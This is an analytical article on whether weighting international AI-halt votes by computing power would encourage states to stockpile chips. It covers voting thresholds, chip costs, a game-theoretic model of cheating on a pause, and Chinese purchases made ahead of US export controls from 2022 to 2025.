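# Chip stockpiling in anticipation of compute-weighted international AI voting

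## Voting by computing power, and why it could reward hoarding

Compute-weighted voting gives each state votes in an international body in proportion to the computing power it holds for artificial intelligence (AI). No existing body votes this way. The rule would matter most in deciding when to end an international halt on AI development.

Suppose that thirty states have promised not to let anyone on their territory train an AI system beyond a fixed size. (Training is the long computation that sets an AI model's internal values.) A council of the thirty votes once a year on whether training may resume, and a state with a tenth of the members' AI computing power casts a tenth of the votes. A government that wants training to restart, or to stay stopped, can then influence the result by buying chips as well as by persuading other members. The halt forbids it to use those chips for the largest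 training runs, but they still count toward its share of the vote. If several governments reason like this, the halt itself gives them a motive to stockpile the chips on which development would later restart.

The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Because they differ widely in speed, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also gives the unit as a "total processing performance" of 15,824, the speed multiplied by the 16 bits, so that chips using other number formats can be compared on the same scale. The paper bases the unit on speed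 because speed matters most for training, and it treats other properties, such as fast memory, as less important. If a voting rule used this unit, a government buying chips for votes would look for the most operations per dollar, even if poor memory made the chips less useful in practice.

A state's compute holdings are the total AI computing capacity credited to it, measured in H100-equivalents, regardless of who owns the machines. States would start with very unequal holdings. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%.

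### Weights and majorities

A voting rule sets how many votes each member has and how many votes a decision needs. The blocking share is the share of votes that is enough to stop a decision. A simple majority requires more than half of the votes, so the blocking share is half. A two-thirds rule requires at least two thirds, so the blocking share is anything above one third. Under unanimity or consensus, any member can block a decision by objecting, however few votes it has, so extra chips don't help it block or pass a decision. Compute-weighted voting therefore gives members a reason to hoard chips only if a resumption vote can pass over a member's objection.

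*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from the AI research group Forethought, traces unequal voting to the commodity organisations that states set up after the First World War. The overview is a rough note that took about twenty hours and drew much of its information from conversations with language models, so its details are worth checking against the treaties. In a commodity organisation, each member's votes depended on its exports or imports of the commodity. This suited organisations with a narrow purpose and a measure that everyone could define. After 1945, around 20% of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting, while 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity. The International Monetary Fund is the best-known example of weighted voting.

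A more recent example is ITER, the project in which China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building an experimental fusion reactor. Votes are weighted by contribution, so the EU has 45.6% and each of the other six members has 9.1%. Some decisions still require unanimity, including electing the head of the organisation, changing the cost shares and admitting new members.

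A coffee exporter gains votes by selling more coffee, which takes years and requires willing buyers. An ITER member gains votes by paying more, which helps build the reactor whatever the member's motive. By contrast, a state that buys accelerators to gain votes on a halt acquires more of what the halt is meant to restrain, and it keeps the chips if the voting body collapses.

### What AI proposals actually say about decisions

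No government or research group appears to have published a proposal that ties votes in a halt body to compute holdings, so the idea is a design option. The published plans come close in different ways, and their decision rules show where votes could be weighted by compute.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty of November 2025 prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the treaty. Every proactive decision needs consensus, and if the members cannot agree, nothing changes. A technical body can propose new training thresholds, and its Director-General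 can change them immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that fundamental changes require an amendment, also by Council consensus.

So lifting the halt would require both superpowers to agree. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it are a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of success, a settled view that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. Holding chips brings no votes in this design, but it might help secure a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave open who else joins and expect the parties to settle it by "relative negotiation advantages", which would plausibly include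 a large stock of accelerators.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describe a deal with no single global regulator, in which each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two powers would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate, while other states would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

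The scenario is vaguer about how disputes would be settled. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators find the method acceptable, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. The scenario's general rule is that a practice is banned everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a decision procedure, since states sign agreements to replace contests of strength with something narrower and more predictable. The essay argues that the gap is probably no accident, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing. A member of the scenario's team replied that they had debated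 how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure, and thought even loose bargaining with full transparency would be an improvement on the present.

"Bargaining clout" is the closest any of these plans comes to a compute weight. Chips surely add to a state's clout, but so do armies, markets and control of chip factories, and without a formula nobody can work out how much another hundred thousand accelerators would add. That uncertainty probably weakens the motive to hoard. Publishing a formula would answer the critic, but it would also strengthen that motive.

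Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a voting formula for a different kind of body, a joint venture of mostly democratic states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Votes follow equity. The United States holds 52%, the other founding members hold 15% between them, and countries that refrain from training their own frontier models share 10%. New members may buy the remaining 23% in stages, and companies may also buy shares, but without votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major ones, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without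 any of the later buyers.

Pausing or restarting training is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so on a plain reading the American majority would decide it. The formula also fixes the founders' portions of the vote in advance and lets latecomers buy votes only from the 23%. Voting weighted by compute would have no such limit on buying votes unless its drafters added one.

Other proposals measure compute without tying votes to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys these proposals, including Haydn Belfield's, which combines an international AI agency, a treaty on secure chips and domestic rules indexed to compute. In his plan, the index determines only how strictly a state regulates.

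### The case for weighting by compute

Nobody has formally proposed weighting international AI votes by computing power, so any argument for it has to be based on the general case for weighted voting and on writing about compute as something governments can control.

The general case for weighted voting is that it makes powerful states easier to recruit, as Forethought's overview concludes. Its clearest example is the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining. The United States wanted weighted voting there, did not get it, and stayed out. Where powerful states do accept one vote per state, they tend to limit what the votes can make them do. They made sure that UN General Assembly resolutions would not bind them, and they accepted equal votes in the old world trade agreement, GATT, because it was mostly a negotiating forum and easy to leave. To work, a halt on AI training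 has to be binding and hard to leave. A state with three quarters of the world's AI computing power would give up the most by accepting a halt, and on this argument it will not let a majority of states with hardly any chips decide how long it lasts.

The same review lists two drawbacks of weighting, a higher risk of exploitation for weaker states and lower compliance. For AI, the argument for weighting also works much less well for China than for the United States. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A treat the two powers as equals, whereas a compute weight would give China about a fifth of the American vote on the *Blueprint*'s figures. China could reasonably refuse, and if it accepted, it would have a stronger reason than any other country to buy chips.

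The other argument for weighting votes by compute is that compute can be counted. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*, the report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives large-scale compute four advantages for governance: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to particular users, inspectors can quantify it, and few firms make it. The report also suggests an international registry of AI chips, which is roughly the record that compute-weighted voting would need. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares compute with carbon emissions measured at the smokestack, since providers already meter, log and bill it. Population and economic output can be counted too, but they are weaker indicators of who could restart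 frontier training.

Allocating votes by chip holdings, however, would require a census of chips, not metering of their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that on-chip metering and privacy-preserving verification do not yet exist at the standard governance would require. A census looks easier. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and Alexander reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Both estimates come from people who want such a deal to look feasible, and nobody has tried one.

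Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to suspect the other of hiding chips. Weighting votes by compute would partly improve the incentives around a census, because governments would lose votes by hiding chips. But they would also have a reason to declare too much, including obsolete chips, broken ones, or machines that another state also claims.

The objection that this voting system rewards hoarding rests on what would happen if the halt failed. Kokotajlo points out that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on how much compute there is, so if a deal breaks down after years of accumulation, the race resumes with perhaps ten or a hundred times the computing power. Scher and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own plan. Because it allows existing chips to remain, a state that broke the agreement might need little time to build something dangerous. Every chip that a government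 buys to gain votes shortens that time slightly. It also leaves the buyer with an expensive asset that would be worth more if training resumed, which may well affect how it votes.

The objection is weaker if chip factories are already selling everything they can make. One state's extra purchases would then leave fewer chips for other states, so hoarding would raise prices and change who owns the chips without adding to the world's stock. But this would hold only until the factories could expand, and governments buying chips to gain votes would give manufacturers a reason to build new ones.

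### Before, during and after the talks

Anticipatory buying means that a state buys earlier, or buys more, because it expects a rule to change. Compute-weighted voting could prompt it at three moments, for different reasons.

Before any talks begin, nobody knows what the voting rule will be, so chips serve as general leverage. Forethought describes a tactic in which democracies other than the United States could buy as many chips as they can and announce that they will use them only within an international project, which would push the United States to agree to one. Forethought lists this among threats that extend to cyber attacks and war, and concedes that many of them look far-fetched today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close. Buying chips this way would help even without compute-weighted voting, either under "bargaining clout" or in a contest for seats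 on MIRI's Council, but the possibility of a compute weight adds to its expected value.

Stockpiling chips becomes a much safer bet once negotiators have a draft. The parties can then read which chips count and how much each adds, and they know the reference date, the day the body will measure holdings, is approaching. States that are behind will want a later date and states that are ahead will want an earlier one, so the parties will bargain over the date too. The talks could also take years. MIRI's *Summary* describes a possible sequence in which the United States and China start with a joint pledge and domestic tracking of hardware, then set up secure channels and periodic disclosures, and only then negotiate limits on training. Chip buyers would see each step as a sign that a count was coming.

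Buying chips after signing gains a member votes only if the body updates its voting weights. Intelsat, which ran the global satellite communications system from 1964 to 2001, is a precedent for updating them. Under its permanent agreements, each member's votes depended on its use of the system, with the United States capped at 40%. Intelsat wanted its members to use more satellite capacity, but a halt body that recounted chips every year would reward growth in the stock it was trying to keep safe, for as long as the halt lasted.

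The published plans would slow such a race, though they were designed for other purposes. Under MIRI's draft, sales and transfers of advanced AI chips need the technical body's approval. Plan A puts new chips under joint American and Chinese control, and Kokotajlo wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would leave late purchases worth little outside the agreement. In a compute-weighted body, whoever licensed a shipment of accelerators would also be deciding how many votes the buyer had next year, so the states that control the supply would have a strong reason to consider votes when licensing sales.

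## What more chips would buy in votes: a worked example

The number of votes a buyer gains from a shipment of accelerators depends on how much computing power it already holds. Whether those votes change an outcome depends on the majority the body requires. This example assumes the world has 100 units of AI computing power: 75 in the United States, 15 in China, 5 in the European Union and 5 in all other states together. Under compute-weighted voting, each unit carries one percent of the votes.

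### Where the starting shares come from

The first three figures match the *Blueprint*'s. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, gave the same figures without a source in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times in September 2026. A bank newsletter, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives almost the same split and cites the US Federal Reserve and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The figures probably come from a database of large computing clusters, in which Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China had 15% as of May 2025. If so, they were sixteen months old when Miailhe used them.

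They are also rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since many clusters are open to remote customers through cloud services.

In October 2026, Epoch AI made a newer estimate, using customs records to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the press figure. The press figure is easier to work with, so the example uses it first and then repeats the sums with Epoch's.

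### Three majorities

If nobody else buys, a state that holds h units and buys x more ends up with a share of (h + x) / (100 + x), because the purchase also adds to the world total of 100. One extra unit raises the EU's share by 0.94 percentage points, China's by 0.84 and the US's by only 0.25, since a state that already holds most of the chips mostly dilutes its own share. Each further unit also adds less than the one before. China's first 20 units would raise its share from 15% to 29%, and the next 20 would raise it only to 39%.

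Solving the formula for x gives the purchase needed to reach a share s, written as a fraction: x = (100s − h) / (1 − s). We can use this to work out what chips would buy under different majorities.

Suppose first that a resumption vote needs more than half of the votes. The United States then decides alone until the other states triple their combined holdings from 25 units to 75. China could triple its own stock without changing the result of any vote. To block a decision by itself, it would have to add 70 units.

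With a 70% threshold, much smaller purchases matter. The United States starts with 75% and can end the halt alone, but it loses that power once China adds more than about 7.1 units, because 75 is 70% of 107.1. China can then block a decision only if the EU and all the other states join it. Above about 14.3 extra units, it needs only the EU or only the others. Above about 21.4, it holds more than 30% and can block alone.

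The same chips are far less useful to a state that wants to restart training. China would need 183 more units to pass a resumption vote alone at a 70% threshold. High thresholds therefore encourage chip buying by governments that want to prolong the halt, or at least to be able to bargain over its end.

If passing a measure takes 85% of the votes, China's 15% share falls just short of a veto, because the other members hold exactly 85%. Almost any Chinese chip purchase would lift its share above 15% and let it block. The United States can already block under this rule, but it can no longer pass anything alone.

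Between thresholds, extra votes add almost no influence. A state gains most from a purchase that takes it, or a coalition it can rely on, past a threshold. A government considering a purchase would therefore look at how far it was from the nearest threshold, and so would its rivals. The incentive to buy would extend somewhat beyond the exact threshold, because no government would know precisely what the others held and each would want a margin.

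Epoch's newer shares change the thresholds substantially. The table gives the extra units needed under each split. Any member outside the United States can add the units that would end American control, but China has to add all the units needed for a Chinese veto itself.

| Majority needed | Change in power | Split of 75, 15, 5 and 5 | Epoch AI's split of 72, 10 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | US can no longer decide alone | 50 | 44 |
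| More than half | China can block alone | 70 | 80 |
| 70% | US can no longer decide alone | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 70% | China can block alone | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 85% | US can no longer decide alone | none | none |
| 85% | China can block alone | almost any purchase | 5.9 |

With the newer shares, American control at 70% is more fragile and China is further from a veto. A drafter who chose 85% believing that China was exactly at the veto line would have misjudged its position by almost six units.

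### When both powers buy

The United States would be unlikely to let China buy a veto without responding. To keep 70% of the votes, it needs seven units for every three that the other members hold. China could add 7.1 units before the American share fell below 70%, and after that the United States would have to add 2.33 units for each further Chinese unit. If China added 21.4 units, the United States would have to add 33.3 to be able to decide alone again.

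In general, if a decision needs a share q of the votes, offsetting one unit bought by a blocking state takes q / (1 − q) units, which is 1 at half, 2 at two thirds and 5.67 at 85%. Under the 85% rule, the other members would have to buy 5.67 units for each Chinese unit to hold China at 15%. A higher majority gives more states a say, but it also lets a state block decisions with fewer chips and makes its purchases more expensive to offset.

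If the two powers expand their holdings at the same rate, the other members lose voting share. Suppose both double their holdings and nobody else buys. The United States then has 150 units of 190, or about 79%, and China has 30, or about 16%. The EU and the remaining states each fall from 5% to 2.6% without selling any chips. China also gains its veto under the 85% rule, although its holdings are still one-fifth the size of the United States'.

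The EU and the others could double their holdings too, which would return every share to where it started and leave the world with twice as many AI chips.

### The price of a unit

Estimates of the world's stock go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. In May 2026, Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put it at around 20 million. At 20 million, one unit of the example is 200,000 H100-equivalents.

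The best guide to the price is the cost of complete data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Chinese hardware costs more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 each.

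One unit therefore costs about $10 billion at the American price and $16 billion at the Chinese one. Ending American control at 70% takes 7.1 units, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which cost between $71 billion and $113 billion. Giving China its own veto takes 21.4 units, or 4.3 million H100-equivalents, which cost between $214 billion and $339 billion. On Epoch's newer split, ending American control costs only about $29 billion at the American price.

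These sums could be too high, because a government that wanted only votes might leave its chips in crates, if the rule let it, and save the cost of buildings, servers and power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip prices leave out substantial overheads of that kind. The sums could also be too low, because the stock has grown since May. If it kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would have reached about 36 million by November 2026, and each unit would contain 80% more chips.

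The uncertainty is large compared with the thresholds. In most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Its estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. That range is about 6.5 units wide, almost as much as China would have to buy to end American control at 70%. A government near a threshold might gain more by disputing the census than by buying chips.

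Even the definition of the unit could matter. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft treaty uses 16-bit numbers. Epoch says the choice usually makes little difference, but it can change the ratio between particular chips, and under the 85% rule China has no margin for even a small change.

### Would votes add anything to the build-up?

These purchases look modest next to what companies already spend on AI hardware. In the same May post for Epoch AI, You estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 20 million, as many as the whole world had at the time. The lower estimate for ending American control at 70% is about 7% of a year's spending, and a Chinese veto would cost about a fifth.

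The owners are mostly American companies that buy chips to earn money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, their combined capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies already spending nearly all the cash their businesses generate have little room to buy more chips to gain their government a few extra votes.

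A halt on frontier training would not remove their reasons for buying chips, either. You's main point is that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Much of it serves customers or runs recommendation and advertising systems, and a halt on the largest training runs would presumably let those uses continue. On this view, they would buy nearly as many chips without a compute-weighted vote as with one.

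This argument works well for the United States but less well for China, whose companies are buying too slowly to keep its share. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Holding China at 15% requires a ratio of no more than 5.67 to one. If spending translated evenly into chips, commercial growth alone would therefore move China further from the veto it nearly has under the 85% rule. To keep its share, the Chinese government would have to add purchases beyond those its companies planned.

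Total spending is also the wrong comparison near a threshold, where what matters is whether the last few units change who can decide. Using Epoch's newer shares, $29 billion could do that. No cloud company would buy chips for that reason, but a finance ministry might think it a reasonable price for a say in when frontier training resumes. The units need not go to China, since any purchase outside the United States reduces the American share. That may weaken the incentive a little, because each government would prefer another one to pay.

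Supply is a more serious limit than money, at least for a year or two. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the shortage to the chips' main inputs: advanced logic, memory and packaging. China also cannot make up the difference with domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

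When factories cannot expand, however, a purchase buys more votes, because the world total stays at 100. If China diverted chips from American buyers, each chip would raise China's total and lower America's, so China would need 5 units instead of 7.1 to end American control at 70%, and just over 15 instead of 21.4 to block alone.

To show what looser export controls might do, McGuire supposes in his paper that Nvidia sells China three million H200s in a year, about 9% of the computing power Nvidia makes. The H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, with faster memory, so three million would be about 15 units at the May stock. If these chips added to the world total, China's share would rise to 26%, enough to block a vote with a 70% threshold if the EU joined it. If they came out of American orders instead, China would have exactly 30%, just short of what it would need to block alone.

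Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is 10 units from a single product line. The industry therefore makes easily enough chips to affect a vote, and the harder question for a buyer is whether anyone will sell them.

### What extra chips do to a pause

Chips bought for votes would also shorten the time a state needs to break the halt. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that danger quantitatively. He built the model to test agreements such as Plan A, which pauses frontier development for five years.

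In Gan's model, a leading and a following country both stop improving their AI systems while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The gap between their systems stays the same, but the later a country secretly restarts, the more chips it has. If the follower cheated on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen system. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader would have correspondingly less time to notice and respond.

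Gan then asks how much inspection would deter cheating and whether both countries would pay for it. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A cheater whom inspectors catch in time falls back to the race. Cheating is no better than compliance if inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it within the response window, and a shorter window requires more intensive inspection to reach that chance. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for inspection, which is its gain from avoiding the race. Under Gan's assumptions, the cost of the required inspection reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9, and from then on one or both countries would refuse to pay for enough inspection.

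The date depends on several assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root.
- The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas spreading to it, a source that dries up as it catches up.
- The planned pause lasts 36 months, and a country can respond as soon as it learns of cheating.
- The leader's own window for a decisive secret advance stays fixed at 12 months.
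- Gan chose the values that countries place on each outcome, and the cost of inspection, for illustration. He did not estimate them.

The date depends heavily on these inputs. Halving the cost of inspection extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. Real growth appears slower than Gan assumes, which would give an agreement more time. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Gan also concedes that overtaking a frozen rival may not be decisive. In his example, a follower that cheats from the start temporarily passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first once it restarts. The danger then depends on what a country could do with a short-lived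 lead.

Gan's model treats growth in computing power as given and leaves out investment decisions, so it includes no purchases made for votes, but they can be added with simple arithmetic. Since computing power doubles every six months, a follower that doubles its stock on the first day, on top of the ordinary growth, gets six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If China is the follower, buying the 7.1 units that end American control at 70% would enlarge its stock by almost half and bring the end of cooperation forward by about three and a half months, to month 15.5. Buying the 21.4 units that give it a veto would bring the date forward to about month 11. These figures depend on all of Gan's assumptions, and they would not apply if inspectors could keep the new chips switched off.

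The United States would not regain the lost months by buying more chips in response. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time depends on its own chips and on the leader's frozen systems. Buying 2.33 American units for each Chinese one would therefore restore the American vote but leave China's shorter route to the frontier unchanged. The extra chips would also speed up any secret American programme. Gan shows that cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9 if the leader's window shrinks as its computing power grows and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive. Freezing or capping the chips that count toward votes would remove the incentive to buy chips for votes, but not the commercial reasons to buy them.

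## Chinese chip purchases before the US controls of 2022 to 2025

The United States has tightened its limits on selling accelerators to China several times since 2022, and more than once Chinese companies anticipated the change and tried to buy chips before it took effect. Although no votes were at stake, these purchases are the closest comparison for stockpiling ahead of compute-weighted voting, because the buyers wanted the same goods and faced a similar deadline, after which more chips would be hard or impossible to get.

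Under the controls, an exporter needs a US government licence to ship a listed chip, and for the most powerful chips this requirement has worked as a ban. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia has been unable to sell its leading AI processors in China since 2022.

### Controls and workarounds, 2022 and 2023

Buyers had no warning of the first restriction. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 accelerator and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia (WorldECR, *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*). Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). In October the Biden administration added much broader rules, which Malay Mail (2023) describes as an attempt to stop China's chip industry from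 advancing.

Nvidia's accounts show no rush of Chinese purchases before these rules, and companies could not have bought ahead of any rule they learned of only on the day it took effect. Nvidia's revenue from China averaged $1.8 billion a quarter in the first half of its 2022 trading year and fell to $1.1 billion in the quarter to 30 October. Much of the drop probably came from products other than AI chips, since Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue fell by 44% over the same period.

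Nvidia responded by making chips that stayed within the limits. In November 2022 it released the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections to other chips, for Chinese customers, according to Data Center Dynamics. It later sold a similarly reduced version of the H100, called the H800. Slower connections matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but a voting rule that counted operations per second would have credited an A800 with as many votes as an A100. Chip designers can be expected to adjust to whatever a voting formula measures.

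By August 2023 Chinese buyers had reason to think that Washington would restrict the A800 and H800 as well. The Financial Times, as summarised by Data Center Dynamics, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia processors. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia processors and had ordered almost 70,000 A800s. The companies feared new American restrictions, but they also wanted to build their own language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Baidu employee told the Financial Times that the company could not train any large language model without Nvidia's chips.

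Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, telling the Chinese business news service Yicai that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). That would explain orders placed in August 2023 for delivery in 2024, though Nvidia also had reason to avoid describing its customers as rushing to buy ahead of US restrictions.

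On 17 October 2023, ten weeks after the Financial Times report, the US government announced licence requirements for the A800, the H800 and several other chips, to take effect in Nvidia's next financial quarter. On 23 October it told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to the main data centre chips, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. Buyers who had planned to collect these chips during the notice period had six days to do so.

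Four fifths of the reported $5 billion in orders was for 2024, so most of it was still undelivered when the rule took effect. The accounts do not identify these orders, so it is unclear how many of the chips shipped early and how many never shipped. Nvidia said that China and the other destinations covered by the new rules had consistently brought in 20–25% of its data centre revenue over the previous few quarters. That share should have risen if the Chinese companies had brought many deliveries forward. In the following quarter China's share fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage", according to Fortune (2024).

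Even so, Tencent had built up a reserve of H800s. After the October rule, its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough of them to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", the South China Morning Post reported.

### The H20 and the orders of early 2025

Nvidia then cut down the H100 a second time to make the H20, which went on sale in China in the first half of 2024. Analysts estimated that the company shipped about a million of them that year for around $12 billion (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*).

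ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for the possibility that Washington would stop shipments of Nvidia's H20 chip, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA as *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. After the ban, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had seen it coming and that every major company had been stockpiling.

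The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions, reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, placed at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of 2025. Nikkei Asia's figures cover only those three companies. One of its sources said they had asked Nvidia for about a million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May, and another valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion.

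The Information counted more buyers, so the estimates are compatible, but they overlap, and adding them together would count some chips twice. They also rest on very few anonymous sources. Nikkei Asia's two figures are consistent with each other, since a million chips for $12 billion comes to $12,000 each, the same as the average price implied by the analysts' estimates for 2024. The three companies were in effect asking for as many H20s in five months as Nvidia had shipped to all customers in the previous year.

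On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely (Nvidia, 2025). Data Center Dynamics noted that, only days before the public announcement, press reports had suggested that the Trump administration would not restrict the H20, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Buyers who expected a rule did not necessarily know its date, and those who waited for firm news would have been too late to buy before it took effect.

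### Orders, deliveries and installed chips

Delivery of an order depends on the manufacturer and on the law at the time of shipping, and a delivered chip cannot be used until it is installed in a server in a data centre with enough power. Press accounts often don't distinguish between chips that have been ordered, delivered and installed. TechNode, for example, wrote in its summary of the Nikkei Asia report that the three companies had "secured" a million H20s, although Nikkei Asia's own source said that fewer had arrived.

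Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips between 27 January and 9 April 2025, when a new US export rule took effect, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025). Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the rule had stopped the company from shipping another $2.5 billion that quarter, and that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next one. The government had allowed no grace period for selling chips already in stock.

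Those three amounts total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion reported by The Information. The match is only approximate, because Nvidia's first fiscal quarter starts in late January and some of the $8 billion may have been for orders placed after March. Still, it suggests that the reported orders were real and that Nvidia planned to fill most of them by the end of July. On these figures, buyers received less than a third of the chips, by value, before the rule took effect.

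In April, Nvidia announced that it expected to write off up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and on parts that it had already committed to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. The charge measures Nvidia's loss on goods it could no longer sell, not the value of the lost orders, so it gives little indication of how many chips customers had wanted.

For a longer view, the table shows Nvidia's revenue from customers with billing addresses in China and Hong Kong, in dollars and as a share of its worldwide revenue. The shares and the quarterly averages for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from totals in Nvidia's filings. The quarterly average for the year to January 2025 is a quarter of the $17 billion that The Information gives for the whole year.

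| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2022, average quarter | $1.8 billion | 24.6% |
| Quarter to 30 October 2022 | $1.1 billion | 19.4% |
| February to July 2023, average quarter | $2.2 billion | 20.9% |
| Quarter to 29 October 2023 | $4.0 billion | 22.2% |
| Quarter to 28 April 2024 | $2.5 billion | 9.6% |
| Year to 26 January 2025, average quarter | $4.3 billion | 13.1% |
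| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $5.5 billion | 12.5% |

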